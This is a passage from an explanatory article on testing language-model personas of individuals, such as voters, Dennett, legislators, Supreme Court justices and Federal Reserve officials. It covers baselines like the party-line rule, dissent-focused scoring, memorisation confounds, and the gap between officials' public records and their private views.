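Voters clearly do not want everything in their candidate's programme. But the experiment is weaker evidence on whether a model can represent one voter, because the models never received any of a test volunteer's own choices and would make the same predictions for two volunteers with the same description. The models could also have beaten the bundle rule by learning which policies were popular with everyone.

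A popularity rule is hard to beat. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had newer open models try to reproduce the policy choices of 1,991 Chileans. On held-out choices, predicting that people would pick the more popular policy was right 67.9% of the time, and adding demographics raised this only to 68.7%. The language models scored between 53.0% and 61.4%. The comparison favours the popularity rule, because it had learned from other participants' choices and the models had not. Still, a model trained on such choices, as the Brazilian researchers' was, should have to beat the rule.

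Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also found that when the models were told where a Chilean placed themselves on the left-right scale, their predictions matched that person's choices less often. The personas' choices did make it much easier to tell which politics they had been assigned. The models seem to have been imitating a typical left-winger or right-winger.

They found the same low agreement with individuals in Brazil, where the models matched 57% to 64% of 434 people's choices. They averaged over both orders of each pair because the published data always list the chosen policy first, so a model that favours the first option would look accurate. Across the three countries they studied, swapping the order changed between 12% and 31% of the models' choices, although a real voter's preference should not depend on the order.

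### The model of Daniel Dennett

A researcher can also build a persona from the public record and test it against answers the person gives for the test. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues did this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with his permission. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, on Dennett's writings. Dennett answered ten philosophical questions, and the model answered each of them four times. Judges then saw the five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing.

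| Judges | Number | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | close to 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to succeed 80% of the time. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

The result depends heavily on who is judging. Ordinary participants could barely distinguish the model from a real philosopher. Experts, who could compare each answer with what they knew of Dennett's arguments, picked the real one far more often than chance. A company that tested a persona only on the general public would get a flattering result and learn very little about the persona's accuracy.

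Even the experts' choices do not show how often the model was right about Dennett's views. If an expert correctly picks Dennett's answer, the four machine answers might all contradict it or all make the same point less well. If the expert picks a machine answer, Dennett might still have rejected it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warned that the model's output was not a reliable guide to what Dennett thought. A more direct measure would be the share of the machine's answers that Dennett was willing to endorse.

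### Convincing onlookers is different from being right

Plausibility is how readily other people accept an answer as the person's, while fidelity is how well it matches what the person would say. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. The study first appeared in 2024 as *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*.

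Researchers took 520 answers that 112 politicians, journalists and other public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers questions from the audience. GPT-4 Turbo answered the same questions as each speaker, using only the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. A representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers without knowing that a machine had written some of them.

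People rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both together. They rated real answers lower when the researchers attributed them to a random speaker, so they were not just accepting every answer as authentic.

Yet people judged that about half of the imitations differed in content from what the speaker had said, and that only about a third were similar. They did not find the similar imitations noticeably more authentic than the different ones. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 of the pairs that people had judged different. In 13 of the 50, the imitation took a different position from the speaker's, which suggests that about 13% of all the imitations did. In 14, the imitation answered the question but the speaker had not.

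That last figure helps explain the ratings. Panellists speaking live digress and dodge questions, while the model's answers were tidy and relevant. The imitations rarely contained phrases such as "I think", which real speakers used often, but the raters didn't seem to notice or mind.

An onlooker can only compare an answer with what they expect the speaker to say. If a Conservative politician privately supports a wealth tax, a persona that opposes it will be wrong but will still score well for plausibility, because onlookers expect a Conservative to oppose it. This is a particular problem for testing individuals, since onlookers are most likely to reject the views that set someone apart from their party.

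Plausibility matters for some purposes, such as finding out how easily the public falls for forged quotations. But a delegate needs fidelity, which high ratings from onlookers do not establish. Matching the person's recorded answers is better evidence, though it does not settle every case. An imitated answer that differs from what a panellist said on television might still be one the panellist believes, and only the panellist could say so. On the other hand, *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' personas matched questionnaire answers, which does not show that they could pass for the participant in conversation, least of all with someone who knows the participant well.

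### What it costs to ask

Asking people directly is expensive. Toubia and colleagues paid $37 to each person who completed their study, or about $76,000 for the final sample. Park and colleagues paid $60 per person for the interview and first round of tests, or about $63,000 in total. Either sum is more than 100 times what Tang and colleagues paid for GPT-4's guesses about celebrities.

The records are also short. Park and colleagues' transcripts averaged 6,491 words, while many politicians have decades of speeches. But length may matter less than it seems, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. The remaining fifth still sampled the whole two-hour conversation, so a 24-minute interview might produce lower accuracy.

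Participants get tired and drop out. Toubia and colleagues spread their questions over four sessions averaging 24 to 45 minutes, but 18% of the people who finished the first session did not complete the study. Those who stay may be more patient or more in need of the money than those who leave. In Park and colleagues' study, only 2.3% of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%.

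People also give answers that make them look good. Someone who gives little to charity may tell a researcher that generosity matters to them and repeat it two weeks later, so high self-consistency doesn't prove honesty. Toubia and colleagues included 13 questions that measure how much people try to look good, but knowing that someone tends to exaggerate doesn't reveal what they would have said otherwise. Personas may make the problem worse. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tracked people's answers less closely on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and that the twins seemed to favour that answer more than people did.

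The largest obstacle is that public figures rarely take part. Park and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues recruited ordinary people, so their scores may not apply to senators or film stars. Dennett did take part, but he answered only ten questions, which is too few for a precise test. If a persona matched seven of the ten answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. A politician has even less reason to help, since a frank answer could end up in an opponent's advertisement. The candidates in the Swiss data that Berdoz and colleagues used each answered 60 questions, but they did so to win votes.

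## Whether a high score shows knowledge of the individual

A persona of a senator can give the senator's recorded answer for reasons that have little to do with the senator. The model may give the answer most members of the party would give, or it may recall the senator's answer from its training data. Neither method helps much when the senator disagrees with the party on a new question, which is when information about the individual matters most.

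### Why dissenting votes tell more than accuracy

A dissenting vote is a vote against the majority of one's own party or group. Suppose a legislator casts 250 votes, of which 20 are dissents. The party-line rule, which always predicts a vote with the party, gets the other 230 right. A persona correctly predicts 8 of the dissents but also predicts 5 that never happened, so it gets 230 − 5 + 8 = 233 votes right.

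| Measure | Party-line rule | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Share of real dissents caught (recall) | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Share of predicted dissents that were real (precision) | none predicted | 8 of 13 |
| F1 on dissents | 0 | 0.48 |

The persona's lead in accuracy could easily be luck. The two methods disagree on only 13 votes, of which the persona gets 8 right and the rule 5. A fair coin tossed 13 times lands heads at least 8 times with a probability of 29%. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the result on dissents. A persona that labelled 13 votes as dissents at random would catch about one real dissent on average, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of catching 8.

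Accuracy can even fall when a persona contains real information about the person. Compared with the party-line rule, each dissent caught adds one correct vote and each false alarm removes one:

accuracy of persona − accuracy of party-line rule = (dissents caught − false alarms) / all votes

A persona therefore beats the rule only if more than half of the dissents it predicts are real. If it correctly predicted the same 8 dissents but also predicted 12 that didn't happen, it would score 90.4%, below the rule. Yet 40% of its predicted dissents would be real, compared with a dissent rate of 8% across all votes.

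Scores based on dissents are imprecise because there are so few dissents. A persona that correctly predicts 8 of 20 might have a true rate anywhere from 19% to 64%. Researchers can get a more precise estimate by pooling the dissents of many members, but that estimate measures the accuracy of the method rather than of any one persona.

### A party average that beat GPT-5

A politician's party can explain nearly all of a model's high score. *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 votes to estimate the left-right positions of 225 members of the lower house of the Swiss parliament, then asked language models to predict those positions. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and estimated positions, and the rank correlation, which is 1 when the predictions and estimates put the members in the same order.

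| Method | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the overall average | 2.29 | none |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with three worked examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Best method using parliamentary records | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Give each member their party's average | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The best language-model method used a summary of each member's party, committees and region, but its error was still almost twice that of using the party average as the prediction. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the party average is calculated from members' actual votes, including those of the member being predicted. But it shows that a rank correlation of 0.94 across 225 people need not reflect any knowledge of them beyond their parties.

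The model's mistakes also suggest that it relied on parties' reputations. It placed the Greens further left than they voted. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Greens are usually considered left of the Social Democrats, but in this parliament they often voted closer to the centre to build alliances. The model also placed the Social Democrats too far right and did a poor job of telling individual Social Democrats apart.

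A person's party predicts their views less well when they do not answer to party leaders. In Gudiño-Rosero's experiment with Brazilian voters, for example, language models usually beat the bundle rule.

### What the name and the party each contribute

A politician's name can reveal their party even when the prompt does not state it. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of exchanges in US congressional hearings, tests whether a classifier can tell a member's party from their questions. The classifier was right 59% of the time, about 8 percentage points better than always choosing the more common party. When the researchers left speakers' names in the text, it was right 92% of the time.

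Researchers can find out what a persona's predictions depend on by removing parts of its description. Kreutner and colleagues tested this by having the smaller of their two Llama models predict members' votes in the European Parliament. They began with only the member's name, then added one attribute at a time.

| Information in the prompt | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "for") | 0.666 |
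| Name | 0.681 |
| Name and age | 0.674 |
| Name and gender | 0.682 |
| Name and birthplace | 0.683 |
| Name and country | 0.684 |
| Name and European group | 0.718 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 |
| Name and all attributes | 0.728 |

National party alone improved the score by 0.041, compared with 0.047 for all the attributes together. This fits with the finding in political science that members of the European Parliament answer mainly to their national parties. Party made the most difference for the far-right group, where it roughly doubled the score from 0.222 to 0.441, higher than the 0.411 the model scored with every attribute. It made almost no difference for the Socialists and Democrats, who supported nearly everything.

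Given only the name, this small model did hardly better than always answering "for", so it seems to have recalled little about most members. When it wrote out its reasoning, it mentioned the correct European group at least once for only 150 of the 653 members who belonged to one. Predictions for those 150 still improved when the prompt included the other attributes, so a model may have information about a person and fail to use it. A larger model would probably recall more, but Kreutner and colleagues ran this test only on the small one, to save computing time.

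One of their published examples shows how a persona can follow its group and get the individual wrong. The larger Llama, voting as a member of the Irish party Sinn Féin, supported a law to restore natural habitats, but the real member voted against it. The model cited membership of the Left group and a duty to the Irish people, and it rejected claims that the law would harm farmers.

### The right number of rebels

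The larger Llama's personas also made many mistakes about whole groups. The majority of personas in a group matched the real group's position in 284 of 329 cases (86%). In 14 of the 45 misses, the real group abstained, which the model never predicted. The model has therefore not fully learned the party line, and some of its errors reflect gaps in its knowledge of groups rather than of individuals.

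However, the personas did not all vote alike. Kreutner and colleagues measured the variance of votes within each national party and European group on each proposal, which is zero if everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.11 in the simulation and 0.13 in reality for national parties, and 0.08 and 0.10 for European groups. They conclude that personas depart from the group line about as often as real politicians do.

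But this does not show that the right personas dissented. In the example of 250 votes, a model that predicted 20 dissents at random would match the legislator's rate of dissent exactly but catch only one or two of the real dissents. A separate score for dissenting votes would settle how much the personas captured about individuals, but Kreutner and colleagues do not give one.

Political Actor Agent, the simulation of the US House, also lacks a comparison with the party-line rule. Li, Gong and Jiang compare its 91.8% accuracy only with other prediction methods, and the rule might do better or worse on the same votes. When they removed parts of the members' profiles, accuracy fell to 82.9% without personal details, 83.4% without past votes and 83.6% without sponsored bills, but only to 90.9% without information about the district. The personal details included party, committees, education and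 birthplace, so the test cannot show how much party alone contributed.

### Crossing party lines in Congress

Helm and colleagues tested dissents directly with their flip score, which is higher when a senator's persona is closer to that of a House member of the same party who broke ranks. Senators with higher scores were more likely to cross party lines. This is some evidence that a persona can contain information about an individual's disagreements with the party. But a higher chance of dissent is not enough to beat the party-line rule. If each of ten senators had a 30% chance of crossing party lines, predicting that all ten would cross would be right about three times and wrong about seven.

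Helm and colleagues suggest that campaigners could use the flip score to help decide which senators to contact. This more modest use only requires the score to rank senators better than chance.

They also suggest why the party-line rule sometimes predicted votes better than their personas did. Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers when Congress voted on the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021, so Republicans could not stop it. A Republican who liked parts of the bill could vote against it to show loyalty, without affecting the outcome. A persona that correctly represented that Republican's opinion of the bill would predict the wrong vote.

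### Supreme Court justices with and without a profile

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave US Supreme Court dissents as much weight as majority opinions by choosing 110 cases with one of each. They asked ten recent models how the justice who wrote each opinion would answer the case's main legal question, yes or no. The models did not see the justice's name or which side the justice had taken.

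In one condition, the models received only the facts and the question. In the other, they also received a profile of the justice on 14 scales, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and whether the constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves. To build the profiles, each model read the justice's earlier opinions, scored each opinion −1, 0 or +1 on every scale, and averaged the nonzero scores.

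| Justice being predicted | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Court's opinion | 90.88% | 82.94% |
| Author of the dissent | 9.12% | 40.55% |
| Overall | 50% | 61.74% |

The two justices in each case gave opposite answers, and without a profile the model receives the same input for both. It must therefore be right about one and wrong about the other, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Meaningless numbers in a profile might make the model side with the Court less often, but overall accuracy would stay at 50%. The rise to 61.74% means the profiles contained useful information about which side a justice would take.

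Ordinary accuracy could have hidden this improvement. If the same rates held for a justice who sided with the Court in four cases out of five, the models would be about 74.5% accurate with or without the profile, even though the profile raised the share of dissents the models correctly predicted from 9% to 41%.

When a justice dissented, the models still usually gave the Court's answer instead of the justice's. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 got more than half of the dissents right. Overall accuracy ranged from 51.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 71.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

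The profiles may also describe a justice's wing of the Court more than the individual. Zheng and colleagues removed the conservative-to-liberal scale, one of 14, and still found an improvement of 10.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the full profile in the same setting. But several of the other scales, such as the one on whether the constitution's meaning is fixed, also tend to separate conservative justices from liberal ones. A stricter test would replace a justice's profile with that of another justice from the same wing. If accuracy stayed the same, the profile would be identifying the wing rather than the individual.

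Recall could explain part of the improvement too. The cases run up to June 2025 and the models came out in 2026, so their training data probably covered many of the decisions. Without a profile, the models matched the Court's answer 91% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. If a model had memorized that the liberal justices dissented in a case, it could predict the dissent from a liberal profile without any legal reasoning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate recall from reasoning and suggest testing models on unfamiliar cases.

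### How recorded answers get into training data

A model can easily pick up public figures' recorded views in training. Parliaments publish roll-call votes, newspapers list the members who rebelled, and biographies mention the votes that made someone famous. A striking quotation from an interview may appear in dozens of articles. In general, the more often a fact appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to reproduce it.

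Scoring only dissents does not solve this problem, because the best-known dissents are the easiest to recall. In 2017 Senator John McCain cast a decisive vote against his own party's attempt to repeal parts of the Affordable Care Act, and news outlets around the world covered it. Getting this vote right is almost no evidence that a persona can predict McCain. A model can also combine recall with party membership. If it has read that Republicans opposed a bill, it only has to identify the member as a Republican to produce a likely vote.

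Researchers use four main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions dated after the training cut-off | Recall of the answer itself | Earlier answers to similar questions; a wrong cut-off date |
| Hiding names | Recall prompted by the name | Recognition of the person from other details |
| Swapping names | Predictions that depend on the name | Recognition of the bill or the person from other details |
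| Holding out the newest interviews | Copying the answer from the prompt | Recall of interviews from before the cut-off |

The most direct safeguard is to use questions that date from after the model's training cut-off, but this requires knowing the cut-off date. Kreutner and colleagues had to trust Meta's stated date for Llama, and Alibaba had not disclosed one for Qwen. They thought it unlikely that Qwen's training data included the votes, because Qwen scored lower than Llama. This is weak evidence, since a less capable model could have been trained on some of the votes and still scored lower. They also point out that parliaments often vote on similar proposals, so an earlier vote in the training data may reveal a later one.

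Recall could more easily have affected Helm and colleagues' evidence on crossing party lines. They used a version of Llama 3 that Meta released in April 2024, and Congress voted on most of their 13 bills in or after that month. But at least two of the four bills used for the flip score came from the Congress that ended in January 2023. The personas had the senators' names, so some of their tweets about those bills may have reflected news reports of how the senators voted.

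This safeguard is also temporary. The 2024 votes that Kreutner and colleagues used were a forecasting test for Llama 3.1, but a current model may well have been trained on the results. Anyone rerunning the study as a forecast would need votes held after the new model's training cutoff.

### Hidden and swapped names

To test for recall, Li, Gong and Jiang first replaced members' names and bill numbers with random numbers, which reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 90.8%. Then they swapped the names of members with opposing views, leaving the rest of each profile in place, which reduced accuracy to 90.1%.

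The swap is the more informative test. If the model had relied on the name to recall how someone voted, it would have predicted the wrong person's votes, and its accuracy would have fallen towards the share of votes on which the two members agreed (50% if they agreed on half of the bills). Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, which makes it very unlikely that the model was mainly looking up votes by name.

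The two tests do not rule out other kinds of recall. The profiles still contained details such as committees, education, birthplace and number of children, and a few of these are often enough to identify a member of Congress. Hiding the bill's number also left its contents visible. A model that recognised a well-known bill might recall that Democrats supported it and Republicans opposed it, then use the party in the profile to predict the vote. Neither test would detect this, because neither changed the member's party.

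The tests support Li, Gong and Jiang's conclusion that the predictions came mostly from the profiles, not the names. They don't show whether the model used the profile to understand the member or only to infer the member's party.

### What a name alone can score

InterviewSim's multiple-choice quiz covers facts from people's most recent interviews. Given only a person's name, GPT-4.1 answered 85.9% of the questions correctly. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. The earlier answers removed about a quarter of its mistakes, but most of the score did not depend on them.

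Recall is one possible explanation for the high score from the name alone. If recall were the main explanation, the model should do better on people who have given more interviews, because its training data probably contains more about them. Li and colleagues divided their 1,000 people into ten groups by the number of earlier answers collected for each person. In the three-option version of the quiz, accuracy from the name alone was 87.0% for the group with the fewest answers (74 on average) and 85.6% for the group with the most (1,375 on average). The number of answers collected is only a rough guide to how much the training data contains about someone, but the result does not suggest that recall explains most of the score.

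Many of the questions may be easy to guess. With three options, random guessing would score 33%, but the correct option was often the longest, which gives a clue. The name-only persona was right 88.2% of the time when the correct option was the longest and 80.2% when it was not. Wrong options can also be implausible for anyone. Asking the same questions without saying who they were about would show how much of the 85.9% score depends on the person.

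Li and colleagues also checked whether memorisation could explain why adding earlier answers to the prompt helped. GPT-4.1's training cut-off is 1 June 2024, and 27,561 of the 30,355 test questions came from interviews after that date. The table shows how much better the persona did than the name-only version when it also had the 100 earlier answers most relevant to the question.

| Improvement over name only | Interviews before the cut-off | Interviews after the cut-off |
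|---|---|---|
| Content similarity, GPT-4o as judge | +0.52 | +0.21 |
| Content similarity, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| Content similarity, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | +0.61 | +0.36 |
| Quiz accuracy | +1.69 points | +1.70 points |

The model could not have read the later interviews in training, so the improvement after the cut-off cannot come from memorising them. Li and colleagues note that this does not rule out all recall, because people often repeat old stories in new interviews. The check on contradictions was less reassuring, because after the cut-off, earlier answers still reduced contradictions according to Gemini and Claude but made no difference according to GPT-4o.

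The larger improvement in similarity before the cut-off is harder to interpret. If the name-only persona had memorised the older interviews, extra material should have helped less with them, but it helped more. However, the earlier answers might have helped the model recall interviews it had read. Li and colleagues report only the improvements, but each persona's own scores before and after the cut-off would test recall more directly.

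### When recall is what the user wants

Recall is a flaw in a test of forecasting, but it may be what a user needs. Someone who asks for Pete Ricketts's view of medical marijuana wants to know his public position, and correct recall provides it. Few people would object if a senator's press officer looked up the senator's earlier statements before speaking to a reporter. Grounding uses such statements openly, by putting them in the prompt.

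This defence is sound for a persona that only reports known positions, although its answers should then include a source and a date. A model that recalls a position from training may be unable to give its source, and may repeat a position the person has since abandoned. Searching the record would avoid both problems.

A similar defence applies to predicting that legislators will follow the party line. If a legislator votes with the party 92% of the time, the party line accurately describes how that legislator usually votes. A forecaster who only wants to know whether a bill will pass may need nothing more. But the party-line rule already provides that forecast without the expense of a language model.

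Neither defence applies to an AI delegate that has to vote on new proposals. Its designers need to know how often it is right when the person has not yet taken a public position, and how often it correctly predicts the person's disagreements with their party. They cannot work out either rate from a single accuracy figure that also includes memorised positions and routine party votes.

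## Whether the public record shows what the person values

Politicians and officials speak and vote under pressure from party leaders, voters and colleagues, so a persona can correctly predict some of a senator's public behavior, such as when the senator will break with the party, and still be wrong about what the senator wants. A researcher who scores a persona's "values" against the public record assumes that this pressure has very little effect on what people say and how they vote.

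### How public conduct comes apart from belief

Political parties can make their members defend positions the members personally oppose. The Australian Labor Party binds its members of parliament to its decisions. In a 2010 television interview, Penny Wong, a Labor minister who is gay, defended the party's opposition to same-sex marriage. Later that year she called for the policy to change and said people had mistaken her reluctance to criticise it publicly for agreement. A researcher who treated the interview as ground truth would mark an AI persona wrong for giving Wong's real opinion.

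Leaders can also keep a question from reaching a vote. In June 2013 the US Senate passed a large immigration bill 68 to 32, but John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, never brought it to the House floor, so no House member's voting record shows whether they would have supported it.

Legislators sometimes vote against proposals they support for tactical reasons. In April 2013, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, supported the proposal but voted against it because under Senate rules only a member on the winning side could ask for another vote. A test set compiled automatically from roll-call votes would list Reid as an opponent of background checks.

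Some public figures speak on behalf of an office. Theresa May supported staying in the European Union before the 2016 referendum, then became prime minister and spent three years trying to take Britain out. When a radio interviewer asked in 2017 how she would vote if the referendum were held again, she would not say. Her speeches as prime minister set out her government's policy, but they are poor evidence of whether she had changed her mind.

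Politicians also take positions because voters like to hear them. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress win support by announcing agreeable positions, whether or not those positions affect policy. In December 2015 the Senate voted to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, although senators knew that President Obama would veto the bill. A similar measure failed in July 2017, when President Trump would have signed it. Six of the seven Republicans who voted against it had voted for repeal in 2015. They may have learned more about the law's effects in the meantime, but their 2015 vote also carried no risk that anyone would lose their insurance.

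People sometimes misstate what they want because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses the idea to explain, among other things, the sudden collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, where many people had hidden their opposition from one another. Obama's record on same-sex marriage may be another example. He told a Chicago newspaper in 1996, as a candidate for the Illinois Senate, that he favoured legalising it, but he opposed it when he ran for president in 2008. His adviser David Axelrod wrote in 2015 that Obama had changed his public position on the advice of people worried about losing votes. Obama replied that Axelrod was "mixing up my personal feelings with my position on the issue", and said he had thought civil unions would be enough. Even with both men's accounts, it is hard to say which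 answer a persona of Obama in 2008 should have given.

A researcher who knows about Reid's tactical vote can remove it. Party discipline and social pressure damage a test much more, because they push a person's answers the same way year after year. A longer record then makes a persona more consistent without bringing it any closer to what the person believes.

### What Federal Reserve officials say behind closed doors

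To measure how much people's public statements differ from their private ones, researchers need a record of what they said in private. The best-documented case is the Federal Open Market Committee, because the Federal Reserve eventually releases verbatim transcripts of its meetings. When the committee is full, 19 people take part and 12 of them vote.

In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to record whether each participant agreed with proposals by Alan Greenspan, then the chair, and compared this with the official votes. Greenspan proposed both an interest rate and a "bias", which signalled the more likely direction of the next change. The original article reported around 30% disagreement over the rate, and its abstract still gives that figure. Francisco Ruge-Murcia and Alessandro Riboni later pointed out an error to Meade, who then published the lower figures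 below.

| What was counted | Number | Share disagreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Voters' comments on the rate | 728 | 11.8% |
| Non-voters' comments on the rate | 477 | 19.3% |
| Voters' comments on the bias | 641 | 19.1% |
| Non-voters' comments on the bias | 376 | 20.3% |
| Official votes on both together | 732 | 7.5% |

Based on the percentages, voting members objected to the proposed rate about 86 times but cast only about 55 dissenting votes. So even if every dissent was about the rate, members voted at least 31 times for a rate they had just argued against, which is more than a third of the times they objected. They objected to the bias about 122 times, so they must have voted for it anyway in more than half of those cases.

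Meade suggests that members have a threshold. They mention small disagreements in the discussion but vote against the chair only over large ones. If r is the rate a member prefers, c is the rate the chair proposes and T is the member's threshold, then the member votes yes whenever

|r − c| ≤ T

Suppose the chair proposes 5.25% and a member with a threshold of 0.25 points prefers 5.5%. The member argues for 5.5% and then votes for 5.25%. The vote alone shows only that the member's preferred rate was between 5% and 5.5%. Meade offers several reasons for such a threshold. Members may think that frequent dissents would weaken the Fed, or that they owe support to a chair who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak up to influence later meetings, which does not require a dissenting vote.

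Non-voters objected to the rate more often than voters, and the difference is too large to put down to chance. People may soften their objections when they are about to vote. But the two groups also contain different people, because Fed governors always have a vote while most regional presidents take turns, and governors may agree with the chair more.

Custom also affects how often people dissent on the record. Meade notes that members of the Bank of England's equivalent committee dissented in about 17% of votes over several years from 1998. She also notes that US Supreme Court justices in the late 1800s disagreed in 40% of their private conference votes but only 9% of published decisions. A low rate of dissent can therefore reflect an institution's rules of politeness as much as agreement among its members.

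The chair is the exception. According to the University of Texas' *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), which summarises research on the transcripts, the final decision reflects the chair's preferred interest rate change almost one-for-one, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. This may be partly because a good chair proposes what the committee will accept. Still, a chair's vote is probably much closer to the chair's own view than other members' votes are to theirs.

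### What changed in 1993

Tan and Lee (2016) point out in *Talk it up or play it down?* that before 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee did not know that the public would ever read the transcripts of their meetings. When Congress pressed for publication that year, Greenspan warned that members would stop testing half-formed ideas on one another and fall back on bland statements.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this worry and found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair once they knew the transcripts would be published. Other things also changed in those years. Greenspan's reputation, for example, grew during the long expansion of the 1990s, which may have made him harder to contradict. Members may also have moved some of their arguments into unrecorded conversations before the meeting.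 Whatever the cause, Meade's average of 11.8% combines years when members thought they were speaking privately with years when they knew the transcripts would be published.

### Turning transcripts into test items

Newer studies use language models to read the transcripts. In *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak*, Peskoff, Wachspress and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate each sentence of the short public statements that follow meetings, and each speaker in the transcripts, as hawkish or dovish. The documents dated from 1994 to 2016. They counted a document as containing dissent if it had at least one hawkish and one dovish rating. By this standard, 47% of statements and 82% of transcripts contained dissent. When a statement contained none, the transcript of the same meeting still did 69% of the time.

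These percentages are much higher than Meade's because the standard is much looser. One member can worry about inflation and another about jobs while both want the same interest rate. A long transcript with many speakers is also more likely than a one-page statement to contain at least one rating of each kind. The study shows that the committee's public statements conceal a range of opinion, but it cannot show how often members voted against their own preferences.

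A persona test requires knowing what each individual wanted, which is harder to extract. In *OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025), annotators labelled 1,044 sentences from meetings between 1977 and 2008 by whether each expressed an opinion, whether the opinion concerned monetary policy, and whether it supported or opposed the claim "We should tighten monetary policy." In an initial random sample of 200 sentences, only 7.5% took a side on that claim. The transcripts have about 980 usable sentences per meeting, so at that rate each participant would take a side in roughly four sentences per meeting.

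Many of those sentences can't be understood on their own. For example, one member said "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal", and the proposal, a quarter-point rise, had appeared 19 sentences earlier. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models that Kanganis and Keith tried in 2025, correctly classified 61% of positions on monetary policy, while people correctly classified 89%. Current models may well do better, but a researcher who uses a model to label the transcripts should check a sample by hand before treating the labels as ground truth.

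The mix of records used to build a persona also matters. Transcripts made up 32% of the material behind Helm and Dassori's personas of committee members, so the personas blend what members told the public with what they told each other. A test against only one kind of record would partly penalise the personas for reflecting the other.

Researchers can't yet use the most recent meetings for this kind of test. According to the Jamaica Gleaner's *US Federal Reserve officials divided on rate cuts, minutes show* (2026), some officials who supported a cut in December 2025 could instead have supported leaving the rate unchanged. The minutes come out within weeks but don't name these officials, so nobody can turn the remark into a test item until the transcript is released. The votes may also have become less informative. EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* notes that, under the current chair, Kevin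 Warsh, the committee reports a vote to approve its statement rather than a vote on the rate. A member who wanted a different rate, or the same rate for different reasons, can vote for the statement without explicitly endorsing the rate or the reasons given for it.

### One governor at one meeting

In December 2015 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee raised interest rates for the first time in nearly a decade. Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor, left three records of his view of the increase.

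| Record | Tarullo's position | When the public could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Television interview, October 2015 | Did not expect a rise that year to be appropriate | Immediately |
| Discussion at the December meeting | Would go along with a rise, mainly to support the chair | About five years later |
| Vote at the December meeting | In favour | Immediately |

Fox Business' *Fed's Tarullo Doesn't Favor Raising Interest Rates in 2015* (2015) reports on the interview, in which Tarullo said he wanted to see tangible evidence that inflation was picking up. He argued that raising rates too early might be harder to deal with than waiting a little longer.

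In the transcript of the December discussion, Tarullo explains why he voted yes anyway. He told colleagues that this was a particularly bad time to dissent because it would "risk the chair's leadership position" (The Independent, *Fed transcripts show doubts about need for 2015 rate hike*). The Federal Reserve's official statement (2015) lists him among the members in favour, and nobody voted against.

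Tarullo's later remarks suggest that he didn't change his mind in the two months between the interview and the vote, even as new figures on jobs and prices arrived. Peskoff and colleagues quote him telling the committee in January 2016 that he had lacked reasonable confidence that inflation would rise to 2%, and that nothing since had given him more. Janet Yellen, the chair, had cited such confidence as the reason for raising rates.

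Lael Brainard, another governor, did much the same. In her October speech, *Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy* (Brainard, 2015), she argued for "watching and waiting". She expressed doubts at the December meeting, then voted for the rise. For both governors, a persona built from public speeches would have come closer to their preferred policy than one built from votes, but it would probably have predicted their votes wrongly.

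Speeches are less useful when an official keeps his concerns private. Jerome Powell joined the Fed in 2012, while it was deciding how many bonds to buy to support the economy. Fox Business' *Fed's Powell had little enthusiasm for QE3, transcripts show* reports that he said little about the programme in public. Davidson (2018), in *Fed's 2012 Transcripts*, reports that at the October meeting Powell warned that the purchases were encouraging risk-taking and that colleagues seemed "way too confident" about being able to wind them down. He voted in favour at that meeting (Federal Reserve, 2012). His warning was about how large the programme might become, which the vote did not settle, so he did not necessarily vote against his own view. But a researcher with only the public record at the time would have seen no sign that he was worried.

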